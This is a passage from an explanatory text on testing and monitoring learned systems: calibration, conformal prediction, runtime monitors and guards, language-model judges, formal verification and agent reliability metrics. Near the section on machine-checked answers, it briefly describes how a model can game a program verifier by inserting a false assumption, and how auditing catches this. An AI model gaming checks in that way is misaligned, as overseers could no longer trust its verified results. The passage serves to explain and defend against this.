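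The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of attributes. Suppose the developers of the braking aid describe each approach by five attributes (light, weather, taxiing speed, sign condition and surface), with four values each. That gives 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. A common compromise is to cover every pair of values, such as low sun with a wet surface. There are 160 such pairs, and because each test covers 10 of them, 16 well-chosen tests are enough. However, these tests can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions coincide.

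Even full coverage of the combinations provides very little information about the failure rate. One success in each combination shows only that the component doesn't always fail there. Demonstrating a failure rate of at most 2 in 10,000 separately for each of the 1,024 combinations would take more than 15 million approaches. Developers can instead use coverage to find conditions in which the component fails, then estimate the overall failure rate from a separate sample that follows the operational profile.

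## Keeping outputs dependable in use

A test covers one version of a component under the conditions at the time. Suppose the braking aid gets through 14,978 approaches without a miss and enters service. Over the next few years, the airline fits new cameras, airports repaint their signs, and the supplier retrains the network. The result still holds for the component as tested, but these changes make it weaker evidence of how the component in the aircraft will perform.

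### Why a passed test ages

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system receives in use and those its developers used for training and testing. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to each one stays the same, for example when an airline starts flying to an airport where more approaches face a low sun. In concept shift, the right answer changes. For example, if regulators adopted a new No Entry sign, the system would have to give a warning for a pattern that used to mean nothing.

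A new sensor can cause a shift even if nothing changes in the scene. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) evaluated a Google mammogram-reading system on 115,973 UK screenings. The system called back 6.3 percent of the women imaged on an older machine and 10.9 percent of those imaged on a newer one by the same manufacturer. The two machines also served different women, which may explain part of the gap.

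The team then ran the system at two London screening services in the winter of 2023–24, without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set its threshold, the score above which it calls a woman back, using data from around 2016. After about two weeks, it was calling back 11.3 and 12.3 percent of women at the two services, compared with 3.8 and 5.3 percent for the first human reader. A stricter threshold lowered the rates to 6.7 and 10 percent. The system still ranked cancers above healthy cases as well as before, so only the threshold was out of date. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that setting a separate threshold for each type of machine cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third.

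An update can also change which mistakes a model makes, even if its average score stays the same. The copies of ResNet-50, for example, disagreed on 16 percent of images despite matching average scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that commercial mammography models get regular software updates, and each new version needs its own evidence.

### A measured decline

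*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. Nobody retrained the systems or changed their thresholds, so any decline had to come from changes in their surroundings. Kopanitsa compared the validation results from before deployment with results from the first six months of use and from the rest of the follow-up period.

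It used two main measures, AUROC and the calibration slope. AUROC is the probability that the system predicts a higher risk for a random patient who has the outcome than for a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The calibration slope shows whether the predicted risks are spread out by the right amount. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme.

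| System | AUROC before deployment | AUROC after month 6 | Slope before deployment | Slope in first 6 months | Slope after month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on wards | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Outcome after a scan | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In the first six months, the sepsis system's AUROC fell by 0.01, but its calibration slope fell to 0.86. The slope later reached 0.69, and the calibration intercept, which should be 0, was −0.41. If both figures come from the same fitted line, a predicted risk of 80 percent corresponded to a real risk of about 63 percent, and a predicted risk of 5 percent to about 8 percent. Staff who act on a fixed risk level would have responded to the wrong patients, although the system still ranked patients fairly well.

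Missing and late inputs, such as pending laboratory results, were much more strongly associated with the decline than changes in patients' demographics were, though this doesn't prove that they caused it. The alerts may also distort the figures. If staff treat a patient after a correct warning and prevent the outcome, the warning looks like a false alarm. The diagnostic system's calibration also declined, though by less, and this explanation fits that decline less well because a warning doesn't prevent a disease the patient already has.

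Other systems have held up better, at least on some measures. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* describes models each trained on one year of Hong Kong hospital data, from 2008 to 2017. On patients from 2018, even the oldest model reached an AUROC of 0.85 for predicting deaths, and the 2013 model slightly outperformed the 2017 one. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues in which 91 percent of 128 model-dataset pairs got worse over time. It warns against reading this figure as the share of medical tools that will decline.

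A model can also fail in practice while its AUROC stays stable. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* replayed six years of emergency visits through a model trained on data from 2016 and 2017. The AUROC rose slightly, from 0.860 to an average of 0.875, but the average daily error in the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Retraining every six months raised the AUROC to 0.893, and retraining every three months gave no further gain.

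### Calibration

One way to limit the damage from a bad output is to attach a confidence to every output, so that users know which ones to doubt. This helps only if the confidence means something. A model is calibrated if

Pr(output is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p.

Of all the outputs with 80 percent confidence, for example, 80 percent should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this ideal. Testers sort N outputs into bins by confidence and compute

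ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of outputs in bin b. Here is an invented example with 1,000 outputs and three bins:

| Average confidence | Outputs | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.06, so the confidence is off by 6 percentage points on average.

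A low ECE can be misleading because opposite errors within a bin cancel out (*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, 2026). The last row might combine 50 low-sun images, of which the model got 20 right (40 percent), with 50 others, of which it got 40 right (80 percent), and the gap would still be zero. A model that is right 81 percent of the time and gives every output a confidence of 81 percent is perfectly calibrated but useless for this purpose.

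*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reports that networks of the time had become worse calibrated even as their classification errors fell. It recommends temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities. Raw scores of 2 for "sign" and 0 for "no sign" give 88 percent confidence in "sign". With T = 2, the scores become 1 and 0, and the confidence drops to 73 percent. Developers choose T using labelled data that the network was not trained on.

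The fitted T may stop working when conditions change. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) used satellite and aerial photographs to test classifiers built on 16 image networks. They fitted T on 400 clear images per dataset and then added simulated cloud. Average accuracy fell from 84 percent on clear images to 34 percent at the third of five cloud levels and 15 percent under full cloud. Low accuracy is expected when cloud hides the ground, but the models remained confident, so the ECE rose from about 0.04 on clear images to between 0.32 and 0.82 under full cloud, depending on the network.

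Neither temperature scaling nor averaging five classifiers fixed this. A Gaussian-process classifier roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. Choosing the best-calibrated network in advance wouldn't have helped much either, since the networks' ranking on clear images had almost no relation to their ranking under cloud.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current image models keep their calibration under shift much better than older ones. This may be partly because some of them are underconfident on ordinary images, so a shift that makes them more confident relative to their accuracy improves their calibration. Developers can't count on the same result for a different model or kind of shift.

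### Selective prediction

A system can also withhold outputs it is likely to get wrong. In selective prediction, it answers only if its confidence reaches a threshold τ, and otherwise abstains and leaves the case to a person or another system. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong. The next section covers abstention by language models.

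Raising the threshold usually lowers both. With the outputs from the calibration example, the trade-off looks like this:

| Outputs accepted | Coverage | Selective error | Lowest possible error at this coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 19% | 19% |
| Confidence of about 0.80 or more | 90% | 16.7% | 10% |
| Confidence of about 0.95 | 60% | 10% | 0% |

The last column assumes a confidence score that ranks every correct output above every wrong one. The model is correct on 81 percent of inputs, so with such a score it could answer up to 81 percent of them without a mistake. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the shortfall from this ideal the selective-classification gap. They trace it to ambiguous inputs, weak models, poor ranking, small samples and practical problems such as distribution shift.

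Better calibration does little to close the gap. If an adjustment keeps the outputs in the same order, the system accepts the same ones at a given coverage, so the error doesn't change. Temperature scaling can change the order slightly when there are more than two classes, but in Rabanser and Papernot's tests on small photographs, it lowered the ECE and hardly changed the gap. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it changed the order.

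Selective prediction fails if the model is confidently wrong. In Lehmann and colleagues' study, models tested under full cloud accepted nearly every image, and about 85 percent of their answers were wrong. Rabanser and Papernot likewise found that the gap widened as they increased the shift.

An abstention also needs a safe response. If the braking aid goes silent when its confidence is low, the crew can't tell this apart from "no sign ahead", so the aid has to show that it is unavailable. If most abstentions happen in low sun, the crew loses the aid when the signs are hardest to see.

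### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. "Coverage" has a different meaning here, namely how often the set contains the right answer. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works with any trained model. Suppose a network estimates the distance to a sign, and the developers want 90 percent coverage:

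1. They set aside 999 images with known distances, which the network has not trained on.
2. For each image, they compute a score that measures how wrong the estimate is, here |estimated distance − true distance|.
3. They sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. With m scores and a permitted failure rate α, they take the k-th smallest score as the threshold q, where k is the smallest whole number for which k/(m + 1) ≥ 1 − α. Here k/1,000 must be at least 0.9, so q is the 900th smallest score.
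5. For each new image, the output is every distance whose score would be at most q. If q is 4 metres and the estimate is 60, the output is "between 56 and 64 metres".

For a classifier, the score might be 1 minus the probability the model gives to the right class, and the output is then a list of classes.

The proof holds however good or bad the network is, provided that the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent images from the same source meet this condition. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it falls within the first 900 with probability 0.9. A poor network still gets 90 percent coverage, but its sets are wide. Its outputs can therefore be correct without being sufficient, like the earlier estimate of "between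 5 and 500 metres".

The 90 percent is an average over new inputs and over the random choice of calibration images. With one particular set of 999 images, the real coverage is usually between about 88 and 92 percent. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that the guarantee also doesn't apply to each subgroup separately. Suppose 10 percent of images are taken facing a low sun. If the intervals contain the true distance for 98 percent of the other images but only 18 percent of the low-sun ones, the average is still 90 percent. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the prediction sets cover all the familiar inputs but systematically fail on unfamiliar ones.

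Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, so the guarantee no longer holds. *C-GRPO* (2026), which applies conformal methods to training language models, bounds the loss of coverage by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If low-sun images rise from 10 to 30 percent and nothing else changes, this distance is 0.2, so coverage can't fall below about 70 percent. In the invented example, coverage would be 0.7 × 98 + 0.3 × 18, or 74 percent. Developers seldom know the distance, and for a large shift the guaranteed minimum coverage may be close to zero.

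Recent methods try to restore coverage, but each has a drawback. The simplest remedy for a known subgroup is to calculate a separate threshold for it. At 90 percent coverage, each subgroup needs at least 9 labelled examples for a finite threshold, and many more for a stable one. At the braking aid's limit of 2 failures in 10,000, each subgroup would need at least 4,999 examples for a finite threshold.

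When nobody knows the subgroups in advance, another model can learn how the size of the errors varies with the input. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) proves that coverage in a subgroup stays near the target if its adjusted scores have nearly the same distribution as the scores outside it. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) also adapts prediction sets to the input, and reports more robust coverage under shift on nine datasets, including traffic and epidemic forecasts. This approach requires a second learned function, and subgroup coverage depends on how accurate that function is.

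*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) covers the case where inputs from the new conditions are available but labels are not. The method uses the classifier's own predictions as provisional labels and adjusts the threshold to allow for mistakes in them. On three datasets of small images, this reduced the loss of coverage but produced larger prediction sets. The guarantee assumes a limit on the size of the shift.

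### Detectors and monitors

If a shift can break both confidence scores and conformal sets, detecting the shift would help. A detector of unfamiliar inputs typically compares a new input with the training data, often using the network's internal representation (the numbers it computes along the way), and flags the input when the two are too far apart. A simpler detector flags predictions with low confidence, but Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, conclude that a network's own probabilities cannot guarantee that it will detect its failures.

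The satellite experiments show why it may help to use both a confidence check and a detector that measures distance. About 14 percent of the results from networks trained on satellite and aerial images combined a wrong answer, a confidence above 90 percent and an unusually large change in the internal representation, compared with about 6 percent for networks trained on everyday photographs. A confidence check would miss these errors, but a distance detector might catch some of them. However, the satellite networks' representations changed less overall when Lehmann and colleagues corrupted the images, so the detector would have a smaller change to measure.

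Even an accurate detector of unfamiliar inputs raises many false alarms when those inputs are rare. Suppose it flags 95 percent of unfamiliar images and 5 percent of familiar ones, and 1 image in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Only about 2 percent of the images it flags are then unfamiliar. A network can also handle an unfamiliar image correctly, or fail on a familiar low-sun image that such a detector wouldn't flag.

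A runtime monitor checks the system while it operates. It can test outputs against known facts. For example, an aircraft taxiing at no more than 15.4 metres per second can get at most 1.54 metres closer to a sign in a tenth of a second, so a larger drop in the estimated distance indicates an error. A monitor can also look for early signs of trouble. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that should stay at least one metre from pedestrians. Frequent violations, even without a collision, suggest a dirty sensor or a mistake in the safety argument.

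Measuring a system's error rate in use requires knowing which outputs were wrong, so monitoring has the same oracle problem as testing. In Kopanitsa's study, the outcome was typically available after 3 to 14 days for sepsis and 2 to 8 weeks for a confirmed diagnosis. Missing and late inputs were visible immediately and changed before calibration did or at the same time, so they are useful warnings, but they can't be used to identify which predictions were wrong.

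Learning which women had cancer could take up to 39 months, so Kelly and colleagues monitored the call-back rate instead. That rate varied considerably from week to week, and can rise because the system has become worse or because more of the women have cancer. They estimate that a comparison with human readers in a single subgroup takes 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, so a problem that affects one group could go unnoticed for a long time.

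Automation can also remove the oracle. When software reports normal chest X-rays on its own, hospitals no longer have a radiologist's report to check it against. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection. By the failure-free rule, 2,995 re-readings without a missed abnormality would support a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence. The hospital would have to repeat this regularly because the result, like any test result, goes out of date.

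### Guarding the learned component

The mechanisms described so far try to make a learned component more reliable or to reveal when it isn't. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that this can be enough for critical systems. They call justifying confidence in the component itself the trustworthiness perspective. In their own dependability perspective, engineers trust the component as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts that they understand well enough to assure. These "guards" intervene when the component does something dangerous.

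Bloomfield and Rushby start from the limits of testing. Aircraft software has to be more reliable than any feasible test can show, so its engineers also rely on a detailed understanding of the design. Nobody understands a large network that well, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative. Nuclear plants offer an alternative model, in which a control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a separate shutdown system provides the assurance. Zheng and colleagues recommend a similar scheme called Simplex, in which a monitor switches from the learned controller to a simple, verified one when it detects danger.

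Guards can greatly reduce what developers have to prove about the network. For example, the York study's target is 1 failure in 100 million hours. If a guard fails in 1 of every 1,000 dangerous situations that reach it, the network can cause one such situation every 100,000 hours and still meet the target. Demonstrating that rate takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, instead of the 300 million needed without a guard. This calculation assumes that the situations in which the network fails are no harder for the guard than any others.

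The approach works best when the guard can measure the hazard with conventional instruments. For example, if a drone must stay inside a fixed block of airspace, an ordinary navigation system can check its position and override the learned controller at the boundary.

A self-driving car is much harder to guard because the guard has to know where the other road users are. Engineers might verify its rule for braking, but the rule can't protect a pedestrian whom the perception system has missed. In the fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018, the car's radar detected a woman walking a bicycle 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and unknown, and never established her path. A guard using the same information wouldn't have known her path either.

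Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the difficulty. A guard that uses no machine learning, such as a radar-based emergency brake, may be possible to assure, but its interventions are abrupt and it misses many hazards. They cite tests in which existing emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and completely ineffective against sideways collisions at junctions. A guard with learned perception could react earlier and more smoothly, but they know of no way to assure it fully. They compare several designs:

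| Design | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| Learned system alone | Unassured |
| Learned system, with a guard that uses the same learned perception | Not assurable |
| Different perception systems feeding one picture of the scene, with a guard on the car's actions | Weakly assured |
| The same, plus a conventional emergency backup | Assured, if the backup covers the hazards |

Bloomfield and Rushby address the perception problem with layers. The learned guard only has to make emergencies rare enough that people can tolerate the crude backup, and weak evidence may be enough for that because the guard doesn't have to deliver the final safety claim. Perception systems with different designs and training data can strengthen this layer, although Bloomfield and Rushby don't assume that the systems fail independently. Two independent systems that each fail once in 10,000 cases would fail together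 once in 100 million. If 1 percent of the first system's failures occur in conditions that also defeat the second, they would fail together about once in a million.

They also propose several backups, each for a narrow set of conditions that they call a micro-ODD. In traffic, the backup might use forward radar and emergency braking. On an open motorway, it might reduce speed and look farther ahead with cameras that don't use machine learning. Another option is to simplify the task, for example by giving an autonomous shuttle its own track.

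The reply is convincing about how often the backup has to act, but less so about which hazards it can handle. More layers of learned perception will make emergencies rarer, but they can't make a forward-looking brake respond to a car coming from the side. Micro-ODDs might fill some of these gaps, but they require reliable recognition of the current conditions, which is also a perception task. Bloomfield and Rushby expect this task to be fairly simple. Until someone shows that it is simple on busy streets, the safety of a self-driving car will depend partly on evidence about its learned perception. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that practical systems need some of both perspectives.

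The braking aid is an easier case because a conventional guard could compare the aircraft's satellite position with a map of the restricted areas and warn the crew without recognising any signs. The guard would still miss an area that the airport had closed that morning and marked only with a sign. There, the crew would depend on the network and their own eyes.

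## Checking the outputs of language models and AI agents

The braking aid has one right answer for each image, because there either is a No Entry sign ahead or there isn't. If an airline asks a language model to summarise an accident report for its board, many different summaries would be acceptable, and the request may be the only specification anyone writes.

The true function g, which gives a single required response to each input, doesn't fit this case. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, describe a more general one. A relation L contains every pair of an input and an acceptable output, so an output y is correct for x if (x, y) is in L. Language models usually also choose their words partly at random, so the failure probability depends on which output the model produces as well as on which input arrives:

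Pr(failure) = Σ Pr(x) Pr(y | x), summed over every pair (x, y) that is not in L.

The same request can therefore succeed in the morning and fail in the afternoon.

Nobody can write out L for the summary, and the request leaves much of it unstated. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) compares this with research on human work, which has repeatedly found that people do more than the prescribed task. It also cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". An experienced assistant might leave an injured mechanic's name out of the summary without being told to.

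The operational profile is just as unclear. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that if a language model translates messages on a social media platform, its use could be described as "social media", "translation" or "predicting the next piece of text". Each description implies a different set of inputs to test.

### Replacing the relation with a check

In practice, testers replace L with something that a program or another model can decide. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows the main options. The firm tests language models independently, and in November 2026 its tests included these:

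| Check | How it decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | A language model judges whether the answer equals the reference | HLE-Diamond, 1,000 difficult questions |
| Test suite | Programs test the result | Terminal-Bench 4.0, 66 command-line tasks |
| Final state | Programs inspect the records that an agent has changed | AutomationBench-AA, 657 business tasks |
| Rubric | A language model judges each item on a list of criteria | GDP.pdf, 100 tasks based on long documents |
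| Comparison | A language model picks the better of two outputs | Part of AA-Briefcase, 91 office tasks |

A reference answer works when all acceptable outputs mean the same thing. Even then, the comparison can go wrong. For example, a grading program rejected the correct value for the rope tension because the reference answer used a different form.

Developers can check code with unit tests, small programs that call the code with chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. Any code that passes is acceptable, however it is written. But unit tests cover only the chosen inputs, and good code can fail them if they require a detail that the task description left out.

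An agent, a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a company's databases, can cause damage while completing its task. AutomationBench-AA therefore checks objectives, which are conditions the agent must make true, and guardrails, which are conditions that are true at the start and must stay true. The score is the share of objectives the agent completes, or zero if it breaks a guardrail. An agent that sends the right invoice but deletes the customer's record would score zero only if a guardrail covers that record.

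A rubric breaks an open task into smaller questions. GDP.pdf has 1,275 criteria written by experts, about 13 per task, and a response passes a task only if it meets all of that task's criteria. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the leading model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 33.2 percent of the tasks. This rule is strict, since a response with a 92 percent chance of meeting each of 13 independent criteria would meet them all only about a third of the time.

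Rubrics can also miss faults that matter to readers. In AA-Briefcase, the judge is given the submitted document but not the source files it cites. It is told to check that citations are present, specific and well formed, without confirming what the sources contain, so an invented citation could pass. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, deals with this separately by giving a task zero if the submission contains a material factual error.

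### Models as judges

Most rubrics and comparisons rely on a language model as the judge, which makes the test oracle another learned function with its own errors. Suppose the judge passes a share t of good outputs and a share f of bad ones. If a share p of a model's outputs are good, the measured pass rate is

m = tp + f(1 − p), and therefore p = (m − f) / (t − f).

Suppose a judge passes 95 percent of good outputs (t = 0.95) and 20 percent of bad ones (f = 0.2). A model whose outputs are good 90 percent of the time then scores 87.5 percent, and one whose outputs are good half the time scores 57.5 percent. The real difference of 40 points appears as 30. Developers can correct for this if people label a sample of outputs to estimate t and f. The correction fails if t or f differs between models, so each model needs its own estimates.

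Agreement with human experts is the usual measure of a judge, but the raw percentage can mislead. If the judge and the experts each pass 90 percent of outputs, they will agree on 82 percent of them even if their verdicts are unrelated. An agreement of 85 percent would then mean very little. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here κ is 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

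The best-known measurements come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which asked judges to choose the better of two answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 81 percent of the time. Chance agreement in this test is about 50 percent, so these figures are stronger evidence of agreement than the same figures would be in the example above. However, GPT-4 kept the same preference only about 65 percent of the time when the order of two similar answers was swapped. The figures are too old to describe current judges, but swapping the order is still an easy check.

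The physics audit described earlier shows that grading errors were still common in 2026, at least among rejected answers.

A judge may also prefer outputs from its own family of models. To reduce this bias, AA-Briefcase uses three judges from different companies. It samples one judge for each rubric item and always uses that judge for it. If one judge favours its own family's outputs by 6 percentage points and handles a third of the items, the overall advantage falls to 2 points, but the individual verdicts are no more accurate. Having all three judges vote on each item could improve accuracy. If each judge is right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right 97.2 percent of the time when their errors are independent, but only 90 percent when they all make the same mistakes.

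AA-Briefcase also allows for unreliable judges when it turns comparisons into ratings. It uses a method called Crowd-BT, in which a judge has a quality η, the probability that it reports the real preference instead of the reverse. If output A should win with probability P, the judge prefers it with probability

ηP + (1 − η)(1 − P).

When P is 0.9 and η is 0.8, A wins only 74 percent of comparisons, and the method corrects for the difference. This correction handles random mistakes, but it can't remove a preference that all the judges share, such as one for longer answers, because that preference will show up in the ratings as quality.

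### Machine-checked answers

Some answers can come with a proof that a program can check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes both the statement and the proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks every step against fixed rules of logic. The reader has to trust the kernel, the axioms and the statement, but not the author, so a checked proof is equally reliable whether a language model or a mathematician wrote it.

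Program verifiers apply the same idea to code, proving that a program meets its specification for every permitted input. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) lists three such systems: Dafny, which has its own programming language, Verus for Rust, and Nagini for Python. A program verifier can check a 20-line program in seconds, even if the language model that wrote it is far too large for any neural-network verifier.

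The largest comparison from 2025, *A benchmark for vericoding*, contains 12,504 formal specifications. Off-the-shelf language models produced code that passed the verifier for 82 percent of the specifications in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. The problems differ between the three sets, so the languages alone don't explain the gaps. On an easier task in Dafny, supplying proofs for existing programs, the success rate rose from 68 to 96 percent within a year.

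Work in 2026 has concentrated on using the verifier's feedback better. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses this feedback to train models and to guide them in repairing failed proofs or splitting up a task. It argues that human reviewers can't keep pace with AI-generated code and that machine-checked verification is one of the few safeguards that can. It acknowledges that its techniques narrow but don't close the gap between a written specification and verified code.

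A program can meet its written specification without doing what people wanted, and a better prover can't fix this. For example, if a developer wants a program that sorts a list but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order, the verifier will certify a program that always returns an empty list. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

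Models can also draft specifications, but the drafts need checking. In *VERINA*, a set of Lean programming tasks from 2025, the best model wrote a specification that was neither too weak nor too strong for only about half the tasks. A mistaken specification is particularly dangerous when the same model writes the code, because the same misreading of the request can affect both.

A model can also get past a verifier by changing what it has to prove. Dafny, for example, lets a programmer make the verifier assume a statement without proof, and a false assumption makes anything provable. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* therefore audits the submitted program as well, and the audit overrides the verifier's result.

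This gap is usually smaller in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, which people proved with AI in November 2026, is short and famous, and many mathematicians can check whether a Lean statement of it is faithful. The specification for a payroll program may run to hundreds of lines, and perhaps only two people know what it should contain.

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) studies how to learn a verifier from examples for reasoning in ordinary language, which has no proof-checking kernel. The goal is a verifier that, on most problems, accepts no false argument, though it may reject some correct ones. This guarantee holds only for problems from the same distribution as the training examples.

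### Self-proving models

Amit and colleagues begin with the example of a student who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The student knows that the model scores 90 percent on algebra tests, but that score is an average and doesn't show whether this answer is correct.

They propose training the model to prove each answer to a fixed verification algorithm V. The model gives an output y for the input x. Over one or more rounds, V then sends questions and the model replies, until V accepts or rejects. V has to satisfy two conditions:

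- Completeness: there is an ideal prover that always convinces V of a correct output.
- Soundness: for every input, every wrong output and every possible prover, V accepts with probability at most s.

The learned model only has to do well on average. Its verifiability β is the probability that V accepts the model's output on an input drawn from the operational profile. Since V accepts a wrong output with probability at most s, the model's output is correct with probability at least β − s.

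Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, tried the method on the greatest common divisor of two numbers. V may have little to do to check a standard proof for this problem. For 84 and 30, a model might output 6 with the numbers −1 and 3 as its proof. V checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides this sum, so no common divisor is larger than 6. If the model had output 3, no proof would have worked, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6.

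In this example s is zero. Other verifiers choose their questions at random and may miss an error by chance. If s is one half, 20 repetitions with fresh random choices lower it to less than one in a million.

An ordinary model with 90 percent accuracy and a self-proving model with 90 percent verifiability both leave about one question in ten without a reliable answer. With the self-proving model, the verifier V identifies those questions, so the user can ask again or try another source. A rejected answer isn't necessarily wrong, since the model may have found the right number but failed to prove it.

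Amit and colleagues give two training methods. In transcript learning, the model imitates recorded conversations in which the verifier V accepted. When such conversations are hard to produce, developers can sometimes choose a solution first and build the problem from it. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model produces its own attempts, and training reinforces those that V accepts. This method needs no recorded conversations, but the model must already succeed sometimes, so it makes sense to start with transcript learning. Their proof that transcript learning converges assumes, for simplicity, conditions such as concavity that may not hold in practice.

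The definition extends to tasks that have several right answers or need only an approximate one. A loss function measures how far an output is from acceptable, and V must reject outputs whose loss exceeds a threshold. For example, a user who asks for the number of primes below a large number might accept an answer that is off by a few.

In theory, the approach covers a wide range of problems, including every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory. In practice, someone has to define a correct answer exactly and design V by hand. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out this limit and trains the verifier as well, but V then no longer comes with a hand-made proof that it is sound. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead studies doubly efficient proofs, in which honest proving also takes a feasible amount of computation. Neither method gives the airline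 a verifier for the summary of its accident report.

### Repeated runs

A business that uses an agent for the same job every day needs it to succeed every time. The measure pass^k is the probability that k separate runs of a task all succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p,

pass^k = pᵏ.

An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of runs has a 43 percent chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding on all of eight runs. To have a 95 percent chance, it needs a success rate of about 99.4 percent per run. The probability that all k runs succeed is easy to confuse with pass@k, the probability that at least one of them does. For the agent with a 90 percent success rate, pass@8 is almost 100 percent.

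An average success rate doesn't show whether failures are spread across all tasks or concentrated in a few. One agent might have a 90 percent chance of success on every task, while another always completes nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth. Both average 90 percent per run, but their pass^8 scores are 43 and 90 percent respectively. For the braking aid, repeated failure in the same conditions was the worst case, because the component relied on later images to make up for missed ones. With an agent, consistent failures may be easier to handle than random ones, because users can learn which tasks to do themselves.

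Artificial Analysis scores AA-AnalystAgent with pass^5, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly on all five attempts. The set has 80 questions about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62.5 percent. It therefore answered 50 questions correctly every time and got each of the other 30 wrong at least once. Depending on how often it got those 30 wrong, between 62.5 and 92.5 percent of its individual answers were correct. An analyst who asks a question only once can't tell which group it belongs to.

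### Long tasks

Errors can also accumulate within a single run. If a task has 100 steps and each succeeds independently 99 percent of the time, the whole task succeeds about 37 percent of the time. Real agents can do better when they notice and repair their mistakes, or worse when an early mistake disrupts the steps that follow.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, uses time horizons to measure how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people need. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the model a 50 percent chance of success, and the 80 percent horizon is defined the same way.

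The choice of threshold makes a large difference. In early 2025, METR put the horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about an hour for 50 percent and about 15 minutes for 80 percent. A logistic curve, the kind METR fits, passes through both points if the odds of success are 60 divided by the length of the task in minutes. The same curve gives these horizons:

| Required success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
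| 50% | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 15 minutes |
| 90% | 6.7 minutes |
| 99% | 36 seconds |

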